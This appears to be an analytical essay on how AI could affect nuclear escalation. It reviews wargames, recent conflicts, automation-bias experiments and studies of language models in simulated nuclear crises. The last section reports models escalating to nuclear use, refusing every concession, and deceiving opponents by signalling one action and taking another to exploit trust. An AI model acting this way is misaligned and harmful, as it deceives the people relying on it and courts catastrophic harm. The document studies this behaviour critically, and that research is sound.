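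Autonomous weapons on opposing sides could also react to each other. Suppose two fleets have defence systems that answer every shot with an average of 1.5 shots, two seconds later. One stray shot would grow to a volley of 58 after ten replies, in 20 seconds. With an average of 0.8 shots, the exchange would die out at any speed. The firing rules therefore determine whether the exchange grows, and the speed determines whether a person can step in before it does. Neither navy would know the other's rules. Remote control would be an imperfect safeguard, because it sharply limits what operators can perceive even when the link works, as Breaking Defense (2024) noted in its report on a wargame with large drone fleets.

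AI could also lead to nuclear escalation by helping one side win too quickly. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told Keating that if AI helped the United States quickly win a war over Taiwan, China would be under pressure "to use nuclear weapons right away". China's escalation would be deliberate, but the United States might not have foreseen it. A government that is losing slowly has months to seek terms or bring up reserves, but one that expects to lose within days may think only a nuclear strike can stop the offensive. If the offensive were also destroying its missiles, it would have a further reason to use them before it lost them. China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, but its rivals can't know whether it would keep that pledge if defeat threatened the government itself.

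### The flash-war analogy

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 9 per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss in less than an hour. Many people blamed trading programs that had reacted to one another without human intervention. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre uses this "flash crash" to explain how autonomous weapons could start what some analysts call a flash war.

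Part of the analogy holds up well. Trading firms could test their own programs, but not against their competitors' secret programs. Armed forces have the same problem, and it is worse for them because they have had far less practice. Trading programs interact every day, while American and Chinese AI-infused weapons have never been used against each other.

Markets also had ways to stop and undo the damage. During the crash, an automatic safeguard at a Chicago exchange paused trading in a major futures contract for five seconds, and its price then began to recover. Stock exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. In a war, no authority can halt both sides at once, and losses such as a sunk ship cannot be reversed. A navy could program its own defences to pause, but if the enemy kept firing, the navy might lose its fleet.

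A more practical safeguard would separate conventional systems from nuclear ones. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests that nuclear-armed states discuss automated "firebreaks" in their command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. A state could install a firebreak without waiting for its rival, because it could still defend its ships, but the firebreak would not prevent a person from reacting badly to events at sea.

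The biggest difference from the stock market is that a nuclear launch already needs separate authorisation. A ship's defence system cannot launch a nuclear missile the way a trading program could spend its owner's money. According to SIPRI, India and China typically store their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so a launch in either country would take further steps. A flash war would therefore most likely leave a president with several sunken ships, hundreds of dead sailors and no clear account of who fired first, and whether it led to nuclear war would still depend on the president's response.

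### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, used a wargame set in a future in which China was the dominant power in East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous weapons. Wong explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

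Junichi Fukuda described the wargame's moves in an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation. After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, the United States launched a cyberattack to disconnect a Chinese aircraft carrier from its AI decision-support system. American and Japanese ships then held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences set to fully autonomous. China only watched the exercises, then followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The blockade baffled the Americans and failed.

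China turned to submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China replied with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew. The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

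The RAND team concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had caused inadvertent escalation. Wong said the machines had escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. But in Fukuda's account, the United States and Japan sank the submarine because they had decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable, and China attacked in retaliation. Neither step required a machine to act faster than a person. The account gives more support to the explanations that the Americans could not understand what the one-ship blockade was for, and that China may have thought destroying uncrewed machines carried little risk.

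RAND also compared how the two sides had combined people and machines. The United States and Japan mostly left decisions to people and sent machines into danger, so mistakes were less likely and killed fewer people. China relied more on machines for decisions but still had crews in its vessels, which is the more dangerous combination. But the caution of the United States and Japan let China choose when to escalate. A government that expected the same result in a real war might give its machines more autonomy.

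This was one exploratory game, so different players could have produced a different war. There was no comparison game without AI, and the autonomous systems were imaginary, so any surprising behaviour reflected people's ideas about how such systems might act. The game shows how a series of limited moves can lead to a battle between fleets, but because the fighting stayed conventional, it offers no evidence on whether a leader would then use nuclear weapons.

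### Later games with human players

In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two exercises that came closer to a controlled experiment. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They led the fictional Green State in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State, over a small ally. CSIS randomly divided the players into a group that received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities and a group that knew Purple had AI but not how Purple used it.

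The organisers had scripted Purple's moves so that it escalated in every round. Purple began with a territorial dispute, then attacked the ally's bases, and finally launched conventional strikes that hit Green's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars and submarine ports. In the last two rounds, players chose a military response and rated the risk that it would lead to nuclear escalation. The groups' risk ratings did not differ significantly, but in the final round the players who knew less about Purple's AI chose significantly harsher conventional strikes. They argued that a strong attack would make up for what they did not know and end the crisis.

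The CSIS exercises can't show whether AI is inherently escalatory, because both groups faced a rival with AI. CSIS reads the results as a challenge to the view that it is, but also recommends adding a group whose rival has no AI. With only 29 players in two groups, the groups' answers to a yes-or-no question would have to differ by around 40 percentage points to be statistically significant. The difference in the final round is therefore the more interesting result. It suggests that secrecy about AI could make a conventional war more violent even if nobody thinks the secrecy makes nuclear war more likely.

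Keating took part in a game at Stanford University's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025, in which American policy experts played senior Chinese military leaders. A naval commander asked to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the area and had been right 95 per cent of the time in tests. Every group insisted that a person give the final order to fire, and kept to this as the crisis worsened. In the scenario, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed Americans, and the two countries came to the brink of war.

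Those choices are good evidence that officials would be reluctant to give up control. The malfunction was part of the scenario, so it is not evidence of how often such systems would fail. The CSIS players also did not have to decide at machine speed. They had time to discuss each round, which a real fleet under missile attack would not have.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched drones from trucks near several Russian air bases and hit nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine's security service said that operators controlled the drones remotely, and that software took over and followed a planned route when some lost their signal. Su and colleagues cite a news report that Ukraine had trained the AI at an aviation museum. AI therefore helped the drones reach and recognise their targets. People had chosen those targets and spent more than a year preparing the raid,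 so AI did not hurry anyone's decision.

The raid is a better test of entanglement than of speed. Su and colleagues add that AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radars and aircraft in 2024 and 2025. Russia had revised its nuclear policy in November 2024 to include drones among the aerospace attacks that might justify a nuclear response. The policy also covers aggression by a non-nuclear state supported by a nuclear-armed one, and Moscow describes Ukraine as such a state. Russia still answered the raid with conventional missiles and drones.

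The Kremlin's reasoning is secret, but waiting was fairly safe. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the raid could not have been the start of a Ukrainian nuclear strike. Russia could still retaliate against anyone else with its submarines and land-based missiles. The attack was also over within hours, and a quick launch would not have saved bombers already burning. If American missiles had hit the same bombers and radars, Russian leaders would have had to consider whether a nuclear attack would follow.

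### The India–Pakistan conflict

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. Su and colleagues say that the BrahMos cruise missiles India fired had AI-based guidance and target recognition, but they cite a blog post from a Pakistani research institute, which is weak evidence. Keating writes that both countries probably used weapons with some AI, and that AI-generated misinformation circulated on both sides. False reports on social media made the fighting harder to follow and pushed both countries towards more aggressive positions. There is no good evidence that AI chose the targets or set the pace of the fighting.

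One Indian strike hit the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming BrahMos missile carried a nuclear warhead. The BrahMos flies at nearly three times the speed of sound, or about a kilometre a second, and the two countries are neighbours, so the time would have been just as short without AI.

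Pakistan did not have to decide on nuclear retaliation in those seconds, because a single missile could hardly destroy its arsenal and its leaders could wait to see what kind of warhead landed. They responded with conventional strikes. Pakistan's military also announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied that it had met. Later that day, after American pressure on both governments, senior Indian and Pakistani officers agreed by telephone to stop fighting.

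Neither conflict became nuclear, but two cases cannot show that the risk was small. Even if each had carried a 30 per cent chance of nuclear use, both would have stayed conventional about half the time. In both, the country under attack kept most of its nuclear forces and had time to think. AI did little to change that, so the theory that machine speed causes escalation remains largely untested.

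### Whether leaders can slow a fast war

Sceptics reply that leaders would refuse to be hurried. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that elected leaders who proposed giving AI control of nuclear weapons would lose their jobs, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up that control. This is a strong reason to doubt that states will automate launch, but a weaker reason to doubt inadvertent escalation, which can begin when a leader who has kept full control of nuclear weapons misreads a conventional attack. Secure submarines let a leader delay a decision on nuclear retaliation, but the enemy's conventional forces can keep attacking in the meantime.

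In the CSIS exercises, players in both groups looked for ways to slow the crisis through diplomacy. Some also discussed striking the parts of Purple's network that supported its decisions, to give people more time to respond, but others worried that cutting a rival's communications would leave its software giving advice based on old data.

CSIS also argues that analysts overlook how better information can reduce tension. During the Cuban missile crisis, American depth charges struck a Soviet submarine that had lost contact with Moscow, and its captain nearly fired a nuclear torpedo. With a working link to his superiors, he might have learned that war had not begun. AI could help in similar cases by quickly working out which ship fired first, or by showing that a damaged radar was near an obvious conventional target. CSIS's players also said that because wars are rare, a program trained on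 past crises would usually treat a new deployment as routine and not as a sign of war.

Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information and speed up escalation. A program that usually predicts peace would also be slow to recognise a real attack.

Another RAND study, for the US Air Force, concluded that a single technology usually enables a failure of deterrence rather than being its main cause, and that the risk is greatest when several technologies together worsen familiar problems. AI targeting would fit that description if combined with fast missiles, shared warning systems and a government that already feared a disarming strike. Governments could reduce the danger without slowing their software, for example by separating nuclear warning radars from those that guide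 air defences and telling their rivals which are which.

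## Human judgement when a machine advises

Bayes' rule and the first-strike calculation describe what a leader should conclude from a given set of numbers. Leaders often reason differently, especially under stress. Advice from AI could correct some of their mistakes and cause new ones.

### Common errors in using advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, can lead people to act wrongly or to do nothing when they should act. A warning officer might report an attack because the software puts its probability at 95 per cent, without calling the radar station that has detected no missiles. Or he might ignore an odd radar track because the software has not sounded an alarm. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, by Michael Horowitz, cites a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues that found both errors. People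 who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people with no aid, even though their other instruments were always right.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's good advice in favour of one's own worse judgement. For example, a president's advisers might refuse to believe an AI that had correctly traced a missile alarm to a faulty satellite. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives a non-nuclear example. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

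Anchoring occurs when the first figure people see pulls their later estimates towards it. Suppose a screen shows a 91 per cent chance of attack, and a second sensor then detects nothing. The correct figure might now be 9 per cent, but officers who adjust downwards from 91 may stop at 40. AI Frontiers notes that leaders similarly tend to stick with the first options they hear, and that many of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came early and were later dropped. Software that could draft a strike plan in seconds would often supply the first option.

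Overconfidence means being surer than one's record justifies. A planner might be 99 per cent sure that AI has found all of an enemy's launchers. If judgements made with that much confidence are right only 90 per cent of the time, the risk that AI has missed a launcher is ten times what the planner thinks.

### How framing could change a nuclear choice

A framing effect occurs when two descriptions of the same facts lead people to choose differently. Prospect theory, which psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, helps explain why. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, usually the status quo. They tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble that is worth the same on average, but will gamble to avoid a sure loss.

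In their best-known test, participants chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Some read that one response would save 200 people for certain, and 72 per cent of them chose it over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Others read that 400 people would die under the same response, and only 22 per cent of them chose it.

An AI estimate could have the same effect on a president. Suppose the software calculates that an expected attack threatens 30 million people. If the president waits and relies on shelters, 10 million of them will survive. If he strikes first, there is a one-in-three chance that all 30 million survive and a two-in-three chance that none do. On average, 10 million people survive either way.

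The software could describe waiting as saving 10 million people or as losing 20 million. From choices about money, Tversky and Kahneman later estimated that the felt size of a gain or loss grows with its actual size to the power of 0.88, so each additional million counts for slightly less. In the first description, waiting is worth 10 to the power of 0.88, or 7.6, and striking is worth a third of 19.9, or 6.6. Waiting looks better. In the second, waiting costs 14.0 and striking costs two-thirds of 19.9, or 13.3, so striking looks better. (This leaves out the theory's separate adjustment for how people perceive probabilities.)

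The differences are small, and a president's horror of starting a nuclear war could easily outweigh them. Software could also show both descriptions side by side. But a leader's reference point does not always come from the display. A leader losing territory he considers his own already faces a loss, and may be more willing to take a nuclear gamble than one who hopes to conquer new territory. If two governments regard the same island as theirs, each may take more risks than the other expects.

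### Aircraft spotting in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people use AI advice in a simple military task. The study recruited 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. They usually then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

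Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to trust it most. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Participants who had got every practice round right changed 18 per cent of their answers after AI advice, while those who had got every round wrong changed over 25 per cent.

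About half of the advice was right, so some of the people who changed their answers most often may have been using it well. The upper end of the curve is uncertain because only 25 participants answered both AI knowledge questions correctly. A participant's background in AI was a very weak predictor of whether they would change a particular answer. The most persuasive adviser was the well-trained human analyst, which suggests that some of what looks like automation bias is ordinary deference to an expert.

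### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in Horowitz and Kahn's sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Because they did not survey the public again, the study adds evidence about cadets but does not independently confirm the earlier findings about the public.

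Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
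| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public. They were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser had been thoroughly tested, and whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference to them. An officer should respond this way, because an adviser's track record is a better guide to its accuracy than whether it is human.

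Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were no less prone to algorithm aversion than the public, but the figures in the last row are probably too high. The cadets received AI advice in 516 of the easier rounds, and it should have been correct in about half of them. If so, the 229 recorded rejections would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe of people who were good at the task. The count probably includes rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it.

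West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this training may explain their better results, but the experiment cannot show that it does. The cadets were all at an American academy and volunteered in 2025, while the public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The adjusted estimate accounts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI, but not for nationality or the three-year gap. Background in AI also did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, which is some evidence against the idea that knowing more about AI protected the cadets.

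### A position like Petrov's

An experiment for an undergraduate thesis simulated a nuclear decision more closely. It put 113 people in a position like Petrov's, in which a computer warned of an attack but other evidence suggested otherwise. Each participant worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, with 105 seconds in each to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first.

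One group had no AI advice. A second had an AI system that was accurate in the first four crises, and a third had one that made an obvious mistake in one of those crises. In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

In the group whose AI had always been accurate, 11 of 35 people (31.4 per cent) launched, compared with 3 of 34 (8.8 per cent) in the group without AI and 4 of 44 (9.1 per cent) in the group that had seen the AI fail. Across the five crises, participants tended to launch once their own estimate of the danger passed about 61 per cent, so anyone who adopted the AI's estimate of 67 per cent would have been just above that threshold.

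Four successes were weak grounds for such trust. A system that is right only 70 per cent of the time has about a one-in-four chance of getting four crises in a row right. Seeing a failure seems to have made people more careful, and trainers could easily stage one. But the system gave only bad advice in the final crisis, so the experiment could not show whether a staged failure would also lead officers to ignore a correct warning.

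The groups were small, the participants averaged 27 years old, and 68 per cent reported no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human, so the participants might have deferred to any adviser with a good record.

Research in other fields gives some reason to expect less automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. The four studies that found no bias, and three that found only weak evidence of it, all tested experts on realistic tasks.

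Other findings suggest that overreliance on machines could be especially hard to avoid in nuclear warning. In three online experiments, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, 2021) found that people relied more on algorithms as a task became harder. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who had watched software correctly dismiss false tracks for years might therefore be slow to notice its first serious mistake.

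### From survey participants to heads of state

Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of ordinary citizens partly on the grounds that fairly junior personnel, rather than White House officials, identify aircraft. Cadets are likewise reasonable substitutes for the young officers who will watch warning screens. Studies of either group tell us little about presidents, who are older, have little or no practice at nuclear decisions and receive advice that has already passed through several other people.

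AI Frontiers argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to follow a machine that contradicts it. The aircraft test partly supports this, since people who had done well in practice changed fewer answers. But those people had received feedback on five attempts, and no living president has had any feedback on a decision to use nuclear weapons. A self-confident leader might also readily accept AI advice that agrees with him.

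Experts may be more cautious when AI advises them. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, ran two survey experiments with American national security experts, who were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. This reluctance would help if the AI had raised a false alarm, but it could delay an order to disperse missiles or send submarines to sea if the AI had correctly detected preparations for an attack.

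The experts also thought an accident in which a rival's AI-enabled weapon killed American troops deserved retaliation more than a similar accident involving only human operators. They knew it was an accident, so the experiment did not test what they would otherwise have assumed about the rival's intentions.

Elites and the public do not always differ predictably. In the Estonia experiments, British citizens thought automating a nuclear threat made a launch more likely, but MPs did not.

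Presidents usually consult advisers, who might catch a mistake that one person would miss but may not make the decision less biased. In experiments published in 2022, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer and three colleagues found that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour conflict, including taking risks to avoid losses. It made no significant difference whether one person had the final say or everyone decided together.

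No published experiment seems to have given AI advice to a group of senior officials deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. Kertzer's groups did not have AI advice. The teams in *Human vs. Machine* acted as advisers to an American president, but the AI in their crisis controlled a weapon and did not advise them.

### How organisations come to trust AI

Individuals also learn how far to trust a machine from the organisations they work for. Horowitz describes three periods in the adoption of a new technology. In the first, people expect more of it than it can do, and automation bias is most likely. In the second, after some failures, they may trust it too little even though it has improved. Horowitz illustrates this "trust gap" with the American Civil War, when leading Union generals kept muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading ones were available. In the third, people have enough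 experience that their expectations match what the technology can do.

A trust gap could lead nuclear warning officers to ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. But Horowitz suggests that slightly too much distrust could be useful when software reports an attack, because it would offset automation bias.

Warning officers need feedback to learn how far to trust their software, and they get plenty of it on false alarms but none on real attacks. They can learn how well the software dismisses harmless heat sources, but not how often it would miss an attack. An armed force could become rightly confident that the software screens out false alarms and wrongly extend that confidence to its detection of attacks. Updates make it harder to judge how far to trust the software, because a new version may fail in ways that the old one did not.

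Horowitz expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to take more risks with AI, and he suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be among them. Autocrats might also like automation because they distrust their own soldiers. Horowitz presents these as predictions because there is very little evidence yet on nuclear uses of AI. Russia does not fully fit the main prediction, since it is developing the uncrewed Poseidon even though it has a large arsenal that would be hard to destroy. Horowitz thinks this is because Russia sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's and so relies more on nuclear weapons.

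Organisations can also build automation bias into their procedures. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these accidents partly to errors in the system's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of relying on its automatic settings. Teaching operators to be more sceptical would help only if their superiors also changed that practice.

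### The Minab school strike

In late February 2026, at the start of the war against Iran, an American missile hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield and generated options for striking targets.

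Accounts of what caused the school strike in Iran differ. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people who had relied on outdated information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen and the relevant computer systems were not connected. The building was still listed as a naval facility. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) says an unreleased Pentagon review found that old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system all contributed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by late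 November.

These accounts do not establish that automation bias caused the strike. If the only records the officers had showed a naval facility, checking the software against them would not have revealed the error. The pace of the campaign may have discouraged a wider search. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Fifty teams working at once would have had about 72 minutes for each target, so the number of people available to check targets mattered as much as the speed of the software. A president who approved a disarming nuclear strike would depend on similar databases and could not personally check hundreds of targets.

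### Fear and moral hesitation

People also make mistakes because they are tired, angry or afraid. Horowitz notes that such mistakes kill people in war, and argues that algorithms could improve performance by reducing reliance on people in these states. When the false alarm of 1979 began, Brzezinski was asleep, and he had only minutes to decide what to tell President Carter. A program would have worked equally well at any hour, and could have shown him at once that the other warning systems had detected no launches.

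*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) warns that AI's ability to act without emotion may also be a weakness in a crisis. Fear of retaliation and the abhorrence behind the nuclear taboo both restrain leaders. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission. His commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, wrote in his diary that Truman said the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. A program could have estimated the death toll but would not have hesitated because of it.

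Fear can also push a leader towards war. In the first-strike calculation, dread of retaliation raises F, the damage he expects after striking first, and so holds him back, but fear of the enemy raises his estimate of p, the probability of being attacked, and makes him readier to strike. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found in 2001 that fearful people estimated risks more pessimistically and made more cautious choices, while angry people were more optimistic and more willing to gamble. Calming an angry leader would therefore probably make war less likely, but calming a frightened one could weaken his dread of nuclear war as well as correct an exaggerated fear of attack.

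AI advice could reduce a leader's fear of attack without reducing his dread of nuclear war. For example, it could lower p by finding that an alarm came from a faulty sensor. If AI recommended a strike and predicted a high chance of success and few casualties, the leader might be less afraid of retaliation and less troubled by the deaths he would cause. He might also feel less responsible for the decision because software had endorsed it.

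None of these experiments put participants in real danger, so they provide little evidence of how fear would affect the use of AI advice. The experiment in the nuclear thesis also gave participants an estimate of the danger and a recommendation to strike together, so it cannot show which persuaded them. Another experiment could easily separate their effects by giving one group only the estimate. Until someone runs it, a cautious government could have its software assess whether an alarm is real but not recommend a launch.

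## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on enormous amounts of text to write text. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* gives the example of a staff officer who shows a model a report on Russian troop movements and asks how to deter an attack. Since 2024, researchers have tested how models behave in such situations by having them lead or advise states in simulated crises.

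How often language models use nuclear weapons in simulated crises varies widely between studies. In one tournament, three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, used them in most of their games. In a large benchmark, eight models, also including GPT-5.2, chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of their answers.

### The first language-model wargames

Worries about computers in nuclear wargames are older than language models. Research cited in *Human vs. Machine* found that nuclear use became more common when the US military replaced human players with computer models in early games. One proposed explanation is that the programs had no moral values or empathy.

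Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran wargames in which one language model controlled all eight fictional countries. On each of 14 simulated days, every country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ran from peace talks to nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 then wrote an account of the consequences, which the countries received the next day. They tested five models, and each played ten games from a peaceful start, ten from an invasion and ten from a cyberattack.

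All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated later. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2 per cent of its actions after a peaceful start, an average of about 1.2 times a game, since each game contained nearly 600 actions and messages. The rate was 7 per cent for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches models to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its stated reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it."

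Rivera and colleagues suggest that models may lean towards escalation because scholars write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, but this remains a hypothesis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found a similar tendency to escalate in 12 later models. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), which appears to describe the same study, reports that Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations and found that stronger reasoning often made catastrophic behaviour and deception more likely.

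Users can steer a model away from escalation quite easily. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, by Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter, repeated the peaceful version of the game with a small model, Mistral-7B. Reducing the randomness of the model's word choices cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Telling it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent, and nuclear actions fell from about six across ten games to none. But the game did not measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave way on everything would have scored well. A user who wanted an aggressive plan could presumably steer a model towards escalation.

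*Human vs. Machine* compared the choices of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with those of 214 human experts in the same simulated US–China crisis. There were 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine, so the newer models resembled the experts less. All three models preferred to hold fire unless fired upon, but the two newer ones were more willing than the experts to let an AI weapon select targets automatically.

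Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices. This is a serious weakness in a tool for predicting how a particular foreign leader would react, the kind Peters wants the Pentagon to build.

### Payne's tournament

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One player led a state with better technology and more warheads, and the other led a state with a larger army. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a feared first strike.

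On each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the other's next move. Each then signaled what it intended to do and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The two sides acted simultaneously. The 30 possible actions were adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder and ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw a description of each action but not the number Payne used to rank it, which could be anywhere from minus 95 to 1,000.

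The side that chose the higher rung gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. At the nuclear rungs, every action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that raised it one to three rungs. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. At least one side used them in 95 per cent of all games. King's College London instead reported that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. The figures for nuclear use may be somewhat too high because Payne counted every action ranked at or above "limited nuclear use", and two of the higher-ranked actions are threats. Accidents may also have turned some lesser actions into nuclear use.

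All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario whose instructions said that the side striking first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would face annihilation. The accident rule caused the other two wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a campaign of tactical strikes in one game and a final warning in the other, and the rule turned both into attacks on the enemy's capital and cities.

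Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action they took was to return their forces to where they had started, which they did in about 7 per cent of their choices. Payne wonders whether training makes models able to escalate but not to give in, or whether they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the game discouraged concessions. A concession ranked below every other option, so it lost territory unless the other side conceded more. Several scenarios also stated that backing down would drive away allies or invite further challenges.

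In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four contests with the other models. When games had a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. Its reasoning on the last turn of the minerals race was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 is usually restrained because its training rewards answers people rate as harmless, and that this training sets a high threshold for escalation without ruling it out. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. He also acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios, and the deadline games included threats to the state's survival. The game also ended at the deadline, so the opponent could not retaliate for a last-minute strike, whereas a real leader would have to face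 the aftermath.

### Signals, forecasts and threats

Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had signalled about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. At low levels of conflict, 84 per cent of Claude's actions matched its signals, but at middle levels, 70 per cent went further than it had announced. Payne considers this a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it.

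Some of the models' private reasoning supports that interpretation. In one game, Gemini wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." But the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and cunning, so a model playing that leader was partly playing the character it was assigned. The game's design also encouraged bluffing, because models gave their signal and their action separately.

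The models could mislead each other even when they signalled truthfully at the decisive moment. In one game, GPT-5.2 repeatedly did less than it had threatened. On the 19th turn it signalled a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes and chose that action, but Gemini had forecast a conventional attack based on the earlier bluffs.

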